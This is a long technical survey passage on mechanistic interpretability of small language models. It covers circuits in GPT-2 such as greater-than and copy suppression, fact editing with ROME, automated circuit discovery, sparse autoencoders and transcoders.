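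"Interpretability in the Wild" acknowledges most of these gaps, and also that GPT-2 small was already orders of magnitude smaller than the best models of 2022. It still presents the result as evidence that people can understand large models mechanistically, and compares the work to research on model organisms in biology, where close study of one species reveals things that hold for many others. The comparison is reasonable for some individual parts of the circuit, since researchers had found induction heads in many transformers. But the circuit explains only a shallow mechanism in GPT-2 small, in which a few stages of attention determine one token in one kind of sentence. Five researchers studied it in detail and still could not account for everything the model does on those sentences.

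"Interpretability in the Wild" also includes a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next larger model in the family. That model also has a small set of heads that write directly to the answer, but some of them attend to neither of the two names. The researchers took this as a sign of more complex behavior than they had found in GPT-2 small.

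## More circuits and automated search, 2022 to 2024

After Wang and colleagues traced one behavior through GPT-2 small, other researchers used path patching on the same model and larger GPT-2 models. They already had the numbers of the relevant attention heads, working code and open questions, including what the MLP layers contribute and why some heads make the right answer less likely.

### Greater-than

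GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a two-digit number above 32. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, looked for the circuit behind this. They generated prompts from 120 nouns for things that last, such as "dynasty" and "pilgrimage", and scored the model by its probability difference,

$$\sum_{y > YY} p_y - \sum_{y \le YY} p_y$$

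where *YY* is the last two digits of the start year and $p_y$ is the probability of completing the end year with *y*. A perfect score is 100%, and GPT-2 small averaged 81.7% on 10,000 prompts. To erase the start year from a part of the network, the team gave that part its input from the same sentence with a start year ending in 01. A part that normally favors years above 32 then favors anything above 01, and the score falls.

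The circuit has seven attention heads and the last four MLP layers, 8 to 11. The heads attend to the start year, "32", and copy it to the end of the sentence. When the team applied the logit lens to the heads' output, "32" was the most strongly promoted token. The MLP layers then use "32" to promote later years. Layers 9 and 10 promote the years above 32, and layer 11 promotes roughly the first 50 of them. Layer 8 works mostly through the layers after it. Corrupting its direct path to the output lowered performance by 14%, while corrupting its paths through later MLP layers lowered it by 39%.

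The model scored 72.7%, about 89% of its normal score, when only the circuit's paths carried the real start year. When the team corrupted the circuit and left everything else intact, the score was −36.6%, which means the model gave more probability to impossible end years than to possible ones.

Hanna and colleagues examined the MLP layers but could not say conclusively how they do the comparison. Most neurons in layer 10 had almost no effect on the task. Each neuron can only add one fixed pattern of promoted and demoted years, more or less strongly, so no single neuron can compute greater-than, but the ten most important ones together produce a rough version. The vectors entering these layers lie in order of start year, which might help the model compare years, but removing the dimensions that show this order hardly changed its performance.

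The circuit also handles some prompts that the team had not used to find it. With only the original circuit active, GPT-2 small kept 88.9% of its performance on prompts about price ranges. On number sequences it kept 67.8%, which rose to 90.3% once the team added another MLP layer and two more heads. Given a war that "ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", the model wrongly favors numbers above 32, using the same circuit. Given "1732 is smaller than 17", it incorrectly predicts 32, using entirely different parts of the model. The circuit could be a lookup table of years that certain sentence patterns activate. The team placed it somewhere between memorization and general arithmetic.

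### Copy suppression

Wang and colleagues had guessed that the negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, lower the right name's score to limit the model's loss when its prediction is wrong. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explained what head 10.7 does on ordinary web text rather than on a single task. The head's main role has three steps, shown here on the prompt "All's fair in love and".

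1. Earlier parts of the model predict a word that has already appeared, in this case "love".
2. Head 10.7 attends from the current position back to the earlier "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

The IOI behavior follows directly. The name movers predict "Mary", "Mary" is already in the sentence, and the negative heads suppress it.

The team supported this account by analyzing the head's weights, as Elhage and colleagues had done for toy models. For every token in the vocabulary, they calculated how the head would change the logits if it attended only to that token. In 84.7% of cases, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell most. They also checked which token the head would attend to most when the model was predicting a given token. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, it was the same token.

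To measure how much of the head this explains, they replaced it with a stripped-down version. At each position, this version keeps only the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicts will come next, and all it can do is lower those tokens' own logits. They compared the model's predictions before and after with the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

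$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{stripped}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{ablated}}}$$

The denominator is the average divergence from ablating the head's direct effect on the output. The result was 76.9% overall and 88.1% on the 1% of tokens where ablating the head mattered most.

This is better evidence than a circuit for one template, because it covers the head's behavior on the sort of text the model was trained on. But the account covers only one head. The stripped-down head also keeps the real head's attention weights on the remaining tokens, so the test does not measure how well the account predicts the strength of the suppression. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain precisely when or how strongly the head acts, and they do not know why training produces such heads. Removing the direct effect of head 10.7 changes GPT-2 small from overconfident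 to underconfident overall, which fits both the hedging idea and the idea that the head corrects crude copying by earlier layers.

### Self-repair

Copy suppression also explains part of why GPT-2 small barely got worse when Wang and colleagues ablated its name movers. Without the name movers, nothing predicts "Mary" strongly, so the negative heads have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the compensation to this. The backup name movers compensate through a different mechanism. They attend less to a name that the name movers have already copied, so when the name movers are removed, the backups attend to the name more and copy it. The signal that reduces their attention is mostly not the prediction of the name, and McDougall and colleagues did not identify it.

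Wang and colleagues had suggested that dropout might cause such backups. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for it. When they ablated one attention layer during factual recall, a later one often contributed more to the answer. Late MLP layers that had been suppressing the answer also suppressed it less.

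Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect on ordinary text in several model families, including GPT-2 and Pythia. They defined it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where ΔDE is the change in what the ablated head itself writes toward the correct token, and Δlogit is the change in that token's final score. If a head contributed 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, later parts have made up 0.3. On average, many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the original loss, and the model did better without the head.

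Some of this compensation is a side effect of layer normalization, which divides the final residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. Rushing and Nanda estimated very roughly that this alone offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect. They traced another part to small groups of neurons in the last MLP layer that had been canceling the head's output and stopped when it disappeared. These neurons differed between prompts. For one head in the 160-million-parameter Pythia, no single neuron ranked among the ten largest contributors to the compensation on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

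Self-repair interferes less with circuit-finding than with measuring how much each part matters. Circuit-finding only has to sort parts into important and unimportant, and a few parts usually have far larger effects than the rest, though borderline parts can still be misclassified. The label "backup" describes how some heads behave on one task. On more varied text, these heads sometimes move names even when nothing has been ablated.

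### One circuit, two tasks

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether different tasks share circuit components in GPT-2 medium. If every task had its own circuit, a complete list of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model itself. They first repeated the IOI analysis and found all the components that Wang and colleagues had described in the small model, but one had a different effect. The negative mover, head 19.1, attends to the second mention of the subject and lowers that name's logit, which helps the model give the right answer. It was the most important single head for the logit difference.

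The second task, Colored Objects, looks very different from IOI. A prompt lists, say, a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks for the color of the pencil. GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three colors but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. As in IOI, some heads detect a repeated word (here "pencil"), and mover heads copy one of the candidates to the output. Between these steps, three "content gatherer" heads direct the movers toward the right object, whereas IOI's inhibition heads direct them away from the wrong name. The top 2% of heads for each task came to 32 heads in total, and both tasks used 25 of them (78%).

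The inhibition heads were also active in Colored Objects, but they spread their attention over all the colors. When Merullo and colleagues forced three inhibition heads and the negative mover to attend to the two wrong colors, accuracy rose to 93.7% with no new errors. Changing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%. The intervention tested whether the inhibition heads steer the movers as they do in IOI. If so, the movers should attend less to the wrong colors, and they did. The intervention is not a practical fix, because the experimenters had to know the right answer to pick out the wrong ones.

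The overlap may depend on the choice of tasks, since both tasks require the model to pick one word from a short list in the prompt. Merullo and colleagues say that greater-than, by contrast, shares essentially no heads or behaviors with IOI in GPT-2 small. But the published lists of heads for these two tasks both include 5.5 and 6.9, which act as induction heads in IOI and help carry the start year in greater-than.

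### Locating facts and editing them

The IOI prompt contains everything the model needs to choose a name, but a model that completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle" has to get the answer from its weights. Meng, Bau and colleagues studied this kind of recall in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), several months before the IOI paper. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching with three runs.

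1. Run the prompt normally and save every internal state.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", so that the model usually loses the answer.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one saved state at one layer and position. Measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer 15 state at the subject's last token brought back 8.7 points. At that position, the MLP layers' contribution peaked at 6.6 points and the attention layers' at 1.6. The team proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the network recall facts about a subject as the model reads the end of its name, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt.

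They tested this by editing the weights. Their method, ROME, treats the second matrix of an MLP layer as a memory that returns a value vector for each key vector. To move the Space Needle to Paris, it takes as the key $k_*$ the layer's average neuron activations at the end of "Space Needle". It then searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris", and changes the matrix *W* to

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}$$

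with Λ set so that $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$. *C* summarizes the layer's typical keys and keeps the disturbance to other memories small. The edits usually worked. They carried over to paraphrases and left unrelated facts mostly alone, and Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the middle MLP layers store facts.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether each fact is best edited where tracing locates it, as it should be if tracing finds where a model stores the fact. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, could complete correctly. Tracing placed many of them outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and a related method edit. Yet ROME succeeded at almost every layer, with an average score of 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's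 tracing result and the success of its edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

A successful edit therefore shows only that a layer can hold a fact, not that the fact was there before. Hase and colleagues then made the editing problem more like tracing by adding noise to the subject and training the model to give the original answer anyway. Tracing results did relate to editing success in this version, but the choice of layer still mattered far more. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) questioned whether the edits change facts at all. ROME scored much lower on tests of whether an edit carried over to synonyms or to the reversed statement, and the paper concluded that ROME changes only the association between particular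 tokens.

### Searching for circuits automatically

Researchers found each of these circuits through many rounds of patching. Conmy and colleagues wrote an algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), to automate the most repetitive part, deciding which connections a task needs. It treats the model as a graph, with heads and MLP layers as nodes and the connections between them as edges. A researcher supplies prompts for the task, matching corrupted prompts that lack the key information, and a threshold τ.

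1. Begin with the full graph *G* as the current circuit *H*, and start at the output.
2. Take one edge into the current node and replace the value it carries with its value on the corrupted prompt. Call the result $H_{\text{new}}$.
3. Delete the edge permanently if this moves the predictions away from the full model's by less than the threshold:

$$D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H_{\text{new}}) - D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$$

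4. Test the node's other incoming edges, then go on to the next node, working back toward the input.

ACDC tests each edge once, so searching GPT-2 small takes about 33,000 runs when the graph separates each head's queries, keys and values. Searching a simpler graph for the IOI circuit took eight minutes on one A100 processor, and some larger searches took several hours.

The team measured success by how well the algorithm separated the edges of hand-found circuits from all other edges as τ varied. In the table, 1 is a perfect score and 0.5 is about what guessing would give. Subnetwork probing is an older method that learns which parts to keep by gradient descent. The docstring task, completing the documentation of a Python function, uses a four-layer model with no MLP layers.

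| Method and measure of damage | IOI | Greater-than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC, KL divergence | 0.869 | 0.853 | 0.982 |
| ACDC, the task's own score | 0.589 | 0.461 | 0.972 |
| Subnetwork probing, KL divergence | 0.823 | 0.806 | 0.937 |

ACDC did best with KL divergence, but on the two GPT-2 tasks it did only about as well as guessing when it used the score the original researchers had chosen. It also has trouble with redundancy. When either of two heads is enough, ACDC deletes the first one it tests and keeps only the second. This is a practical problem in GPT-2 small, which has backup heads.

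### Replacing the test with a gradient

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, avoided the separate run for each edge. Their method, edge attribution patching, estimates the effect of corrupting an edge from the slope of the score *L* at the edge's normal value:

$$L(\text{edge corrupted}) - L(\text{normal}) \approx (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{T}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}$$

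$e_{\text{clean}}$ and $e_{\text{corr}}$ are the values the edge carries on the normal and the corrupted prompt. One run on each prompt gives these values, and one backward pass, which is how training computes gradients, gives the slopes for all edges at once. Three passes replace tens of thousands. The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest estimates in absolute value. KL divergence cannot serve as *L* because it is at its minimum of zero when nothing has changed, so every slope is zero there.

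The estimate assumes that the score changes in a straight line. Suppose an edge carries 2 on the normal prompt and 5 on the corrupted one, and the score's slope at 2 is −0.4. The estimated change is 3 × −0.4 = −1.2, but if the curve levels off between 2 and 5, the true change might be only −0.6. On the docstring task, Syed and colleagues found that the estimates were on average about twice the true effects and only weakly related to them, with an R² of 0.27.

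Even so, edge attribution patching matched the hand-found circuits better than ACDC on two of the three tasks. A method can rank edges usefully while getting the size of their effects wrong. The result also shows that the hand-found circuits are a loose standard, since a poor approximation of the patching test beat an algorithm that ran the test itself. These circuits have known omissions and probably some unnecessary edges. On the docstring task, selecting edges with edge attribution patching and then running ACDC on them worked better than edge attribution patching alone. Later work tried to improve the approximation. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review, describes a version that integrates gradients to make the circuits more faithful, and *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction.

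### What the searches turned up

On the greater-than task, one ACDC search kept 68 edges, all of which people had already found by hand. On IOI, a search kept nine heads, all among the 26 already known. These results show that the algorithm works, but a benchmark made of known circuits gives no credit for finding new ones.

Conmy and colleagues describe an early use of ACDC on a behavior that nobody had mapped. Chris Mathwin and colleagues ran it on sentences such as "So Sarah is a really nice person, isn't", which GPT-2 small should continue with "she". The search showed that heads 4.3 and 6.0 move information about the name to the word "is", where MLP layer 7 processes it and two later heads read it. Few people would have thought to look at "is", and MLP layers mattered more than in IOI. But the circuit is another shallow mechanism, since it moves one piece of information through a few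 stages to settle one token. ACDC returned only the connections, and people had to work out what the parts did.

ACDC was weakest at finding the heads from which researchers learned the most in this period. The nine-head IOI circuit it found lacks both negative name movers. ACDC found them only at a much lower threshold, in a graph of 443 edges that also included several heads absent from the IOI paper. When ACDC used the logit difference as its metric, it did not find them at any threshold. McDougall and colleagues worked out what one of them, head 10.7, does by studying it directly.

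## Sparse autoencoders on Pythia, GPT-2 small and Gemma 2, 2023 to 2024

By 2023 researchers knew which attention heads carry a name through GPT-2 small, but not how the 768 numbers of the residual stream encode "John". They also had no good way to break an MLP layer into parts with clear roles. Many turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for both problems. An SAE is a small network that learns to express a model's activations (the numbers the model computes as it runs) as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

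### Why neurons are hard to read

Many neurons in an MLP layer are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, which makes the layer hard to interpret neuron by neuron. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

A likely cause is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A feature here is a property of the text that the model represents, such as "this is Arabic". A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but a network could store three features in it along (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which lie 120 degrees apart. A later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's direction.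 If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting negative readings to zero leaves only the correct one. If the first two features are both active at strength 1, they partly cancel, and both readings are only 0.5. Superposition therefore works well when few features are active at once.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Olah and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated superposition in very small networks. It can arise in ordinary training if the useful features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most of the data.

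Bricken and colleagues first tried to avoid the problem by training models without superposition, even forcing them to use one neuron at a time. The neurons still mixed features, because mixing can reduce the loss that training minimizes. Suppose the next token is A, B, C or D with equal probability, a separate feature signals each one, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A perfectly and guesses among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 (about 0.82). If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2 (about 0.69). The team concluded that it would have to separate the features after training.

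### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector *x* into a much longer list of numbers *f*, most of them zero, and the decoder turns the list back into an approximation of *x*:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of *f* gives the strength of one latent, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that latent's direction. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, use the word "latent" to keep what the SAE learns separate from the features that the model may really use. Training minimizes

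$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second penalizes the total strength of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Researchers usually fix the length of each direction at 1, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller. Training uses no labels to specify which features the SAE should find.

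The three directions in the plane can serve as a small dictionary. The table shows three ways to describe the vector *x* = (2, 0) with them, using λ = 0.4 and no decoder bias.

| Strengths of the three latents | Reconstruction | Squared error | Sparsity penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 1 | (2, 0) | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1.8, 0, 0 | (1.8, 0) | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

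The first two descriptions are exact, but the sparsity penalty is lower for the one that uses a single latent. The third is slightly wrong, yet it has the lowest loss because understating a latent's strength reduces the penalty. Researchers call this understatement shrinkage.

Two later designs avoid this problem. A TopK SAE keeps the *k* largest entries of *f*, sets the rest to zero and drops the penalty. The researcher sets the number of active latents directly, but it is the same for every token, however complicated the text. A JumpReLU SAE gives each latent its own learned threshold θ. Values above θ pass through unchanged and all others become zero, so the number of active latents can vary from token to token. Its penalty counts the active latents instead of summing their strengths, so a strong latent adds no more to the penalty than a weak one.

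### The first dictionaries

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. One training run took less than an hour on a single A40 GPU.

A dictionary can have thousands of latents, so the team automated the scoring. They gave GPT-4 five passages that strongly activated a latent and had it write a description. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the latent's strength on each token of ten other passages. The latent's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. Among the first five latents of one layer, the one described as "words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55 and the one described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11. On average, latents scored much higher than the stream's dimensions, random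 directions, and the directions found by principal component analysis and independent component analysis. But this advantage shrank in deeper layers. In layer 4 of the small model, the latents were about as interpretable as independent components, and in the last layer they were barely better than the alternatives.

Cunningham and colleagues also returned to indirect object identification. They ran Pythia-410M on a sentence whose answer was "Bob" and on the same sentence with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", then copied latents one at a time from the second run into the first. They needed fewer latents than principal components to bring the model's predictions equally close to the "Vanessa" run's. The latents therefore isolated information about the name more precisely, although they had not been trained on this task.

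The dictionaries missed a good deal of the information in the activations. Replacing the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40. A perplexity of 40 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens, so this is a large loss for a change to one layer. On MLP layers, many latents never activated. Reconstruction improved steadily as the team allowed more latents to be active, without suddenly leveling off. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to divide the activations into features.

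A few weeks later, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons. They described the transformer as perhaps the simplest language model that "we profoundly don't understand". They trained SAEs on 8 billion of its MLP activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, and looked most closely at one with 4,096.

One latent in this dictionary responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Removing the latent makes the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and forcing it to a high value makes the model produce Arabic characters after a list of English numerals. No single neuron is equivalent to this latent, and the most similar one responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

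The team chose that example because it was easy to test. To judge typical latents, one author scored a sample of latents and neurons without knowing which was which. The scoring covered weak activations as well as strong ones, since a neuron can look consistent at its strongest activations and mixed elsewhere. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the author could not guess what it represented. The median latent scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The team also shuffled the transformer's weights and trained an SAE on the shuffled model. The only latents they could interpret there were for single tokens, so the original latents reflect what the model learned and not only patterns in the text.

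When the SAE's output replaced the real MLP activations, the model kept 79% of the benefit it gets from the MLP layer. The largest dictionary raised this to 94.5%. These percentages measure how well the SAE copies the layer. They don't show how much of the layer anyone understands, because a latent can improve the reconstruction without having a clear meaning.

Bricken and colleagues also found that latents split as the dictionary grows. In a dictionary of 512 latents, one responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A dictionary of 4,096 had three base64 latents: one responded mostly to letters, one to digits, and the last to base64 strings that decode to readable text, a distinction no one had thought to look for. Larger dictionaries had even more. The team suspected that smaller dictionaries summarize a larger set of true features, but splitting also makes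 it hard to say what a complete list of features would be.

The median latent had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match in a second transformer trained from a different random initialization, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Both models had the same architecture and training data, so this is only a weak form of universality.

### GPT-2 small and GPT-4

In February 2024 Joseph Bloom released SAEs for the residual stream at all 12 layers of GPT-2 small. According to the page that hosts them, *GPT2 Small SAEs*, each SAE has about 25,000 latents, 32 times the width of the stream, and was trained on 300 million tokens. Within a day of the announcement, *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, a reader found an error in the code meant to revive inactive latents. Bloom investigated and reported that the method had not worked as intended but that the SAEs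 were still quite good. Anyone can look up the latents on Neuronpedia, a public website that collects SAEs. The site lists five releases of SAEs for GPT-2 small between February and July 2024, and was still adding material on the model in November 2026.

One of the five, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), came from OpenAI. The team trained TopK SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small and on GPT-4, then one of the strongest models in use. Their largest SAE for GPT-4 had 16 million latents and was trained on 40 billion tokens. Many latents in large SAEs go dead, meaning they stop activating during training, and the team saw this happen to up to 90% of them without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in the largest SAE by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and training dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones had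 missed.

Reconstruction error fell smoothly and predictably as the dictionary grew, but toward a limit above zero, which might mean that part of the activations is noise or has structure that SAEs cannot capture. Larger language models needed more latents to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as latents were added. The dictionary sizes that suit GPT-2 small are therefore of little help in estimating how large a dictionary a frontier model would need.

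Gao and colleagues also showed that an SAE's apparent quality depends heavily on the measure used. By one common measure, their largest SAE recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's performance. That measure compares the SAE with setting the residual stream to zero, which damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well. The team preferred to measure how much training compute a model would need to match the loss of GPT-4 with the SAE inserted, which came to 10% of the compute used to train GPT-4.

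Latents that give good reconstructions can also be hard for a person to describe. An explanation can get a high automated score even when it is too broad. If a latent activates only at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", the explanation "the word stop" covers every case but is wrong for most uses of the word. To measure explanations more strictly, the team had a program write each one as a short pattern of tokens. The program took a passage that activated the latent, cut it down to the shortest ending that still did so, and replaced any token that made no difference with a wildcard. The team then computed the latents of GPT-2 small from these patterns alone and fed the result back into the model. The patterns explained more of the model than statistics about pairs of adjacent tokens would. This is a low standard, but few other results measure how much of GPT-2 small's behavior on ordinary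 text is preserved when only the explained part is kept. For GPT-4, the team reported that many of the latents' activations still had no single clear meaning.

### Circuits made of latents

A head-level circuit shows which heads matter but not how they encode the signals they send. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes SAEs for the output of every attention layer in GPT-2 small. The researchers tested them on indirect object identification, the model's best-studied behavior, by replacing each layer's output with its reconstruction and measuring the logit difference. The SAEs were too inaccurate at layer 0, which contains two of the duplicate token heads, and in the later layers, which contain the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, so the researchers could not trace the whole circuit in terms of latents. They suspected that the late SAEs had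 no latents for the negative name movers.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, got further with a smaller model, Pythia-70M. They wrote each activation as an exact sum,

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of latent *i*, *b* is a constant and ε is whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. They treated every latent and every error term as a node in the network. To estimate each node's effect on the output, they used the gradient method that Syed and colleagues had applied to connections between heads, but averaged the slope over ten points between the two prompts' values instead of trusting the slope at one end.

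Their first test was agreement between subject and verb. After "The athlete that the managers like", the model should give "does" a higher probability than "do", even though the plural "managers" is closer to the verb. In the circuit for such sentences, some latents detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and promote verbs that match. Others detect the end of the inserted clause and move information about the subject to that point. The circuit for sentences with a prepositional phrase, such as "The secretaries near the cars", shared many of the same latents. Pythia-70M therefore handles the two grammatical structures in much the same way.

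Across the agreement tasks, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. But the nodes include error terms, each of which can contain a lot of unexplained information. When the researchers removed the error terms for the residual stream, the model's performance collapsed. The circuit they annotated by hand, which had 86 nodes, was also much less complete. Its faithfulness was 0.21, meaning it explained about a fifth of the behavior.

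Marks and colleagues then used latents to change what a classifier relied on. They trained a classifier on top of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but gave it only male professors and female nurses, so it could fit the labels using either profession or gender. Their correction method, SHIFT, had four steps.

1. Find the latents that most affect the classifier's answers. There were 67.
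2. Have a person read the passages that activate each latent, and judge whether it is relevant to profession. The person rejected 55, such as latents that promote words associated with women.
3. Ablate the rejected latents.
4. Optionally, train the classifier a little more on the original biased data.

The table shows accuracy on a balanced set with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. An accuracy of 50% on gender means the classifier's answers no longer reveal a person's gender.

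| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Profession, worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| The 55 neurons most responsible for gender removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT used no balanced labels but did nearly as well as training on balanced data. The neuron method used those labels to choose which neurons to remove and still did much worse. Marks and colleagues had also planned to have a person choose neurons by reading them, but gave up because almost none made sense. SHIFT is one of the few results from these small models with a clear practical use. Its success depended on a cue that a person could easily recognize in the latents, and the researchers built the data to contain only one such cue.

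The same team also automatically grouped passages by how Pythia-70M processed them and generated circuits for thousands of groups. In one group, the model continued sequences such as "A3 … A" with "4". The circuit combined a general latent for counting upward with several induction latents, each for one narrow pattern, so what had looked like one behavior involved several mechanisms. Because these circuits came from ordinary text, they didn't depend on researchers' templates, which had limited earlier work, but each still explained only the choice of a single next token.

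### Transcoders

SAEs describe the activations before and after an MLP layer but not the computation between them. A latent before the layer influences one after it through many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, so the strength of the connection depends on the input. If a latent for Polish surnames activates a later latent on one prompt, this doesn't show whether it always does, or whether English surnames would do the same.

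Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replaced the MLP layer itself. A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it learns to produce the layer's output from the layer's input:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\text{loss} = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

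Latent *i* adds its decoder direction $d_i$ to the residual stream in proportion to its strength, and latent *j* in a later transcoder reads the stream along its encoder direction $e_j$. The direct contribution of *i* to *j* is therefore

$$z_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

Only the first factor depends on the text. If the dot product is 0.4 and latent *i* has strength 3, it contributes 1.2 to the input of latent *j*. On another prompt the strength may be 1 and the contribution 0.4, but the dot product is the same on every prompt, and a researcher can calculate it without running the model. Elhage and colleagues had analyzed attention-only transformers by reading connections from their weights, and this extends that kind of analysis to MLP layers.

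By the same reasoning, multiplying a latent's encoder direction by the model's table of token vectors shows which tokens activate the latent most directly. For one latent in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". From these, the researchers could guess that the latent responds to surnames, mainly Polish ones, before looking at any text. They also applied transcoders to the greater-than circuit that Hanna and colleagues found.

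To compare how interpretable transcoder and SAE latents are, Dunefsky and colleagues mixed 50 latents from a transcoder on Pythia-410M with 50 from an SAE on the same layer's input and judged them without knowing their origin. They could interpret 41 of the transcoder's latents and 38 of the SAE's, too small a difference to favor either. Among these, 16 of the SAE's latents but only 6 of the transcoder's seemed to respond to one token regardless of context. A transcoder replaces the original layer, so the connections it reveals describe the model only as well as the transcoder imitates that layer. Some later work on attribution graphs used transcoders to trace a model's computation through its MLP layers.

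### Days of the week on a circle

SAEs and transcoders treat a feature as one direction with a strength. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports features that need at least two dimensions. When a model's activations for the seven days of the week are projected onto the right plane, they lie in order around a circle, roughly evenly spaced, with Sunday next to Monday. The activations for the twelve months also form a circle. A single direction could not arrange the days this way, because it would put the first and last days at opposite ends.

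The activations for plain weekdays form separate clusters around the circle, so they don't show whether the model uses the circle as a continuous scale of time. To test this, the researchers gave Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The early version of each day fell closer to the day before, and the late version fell closer to the day after.

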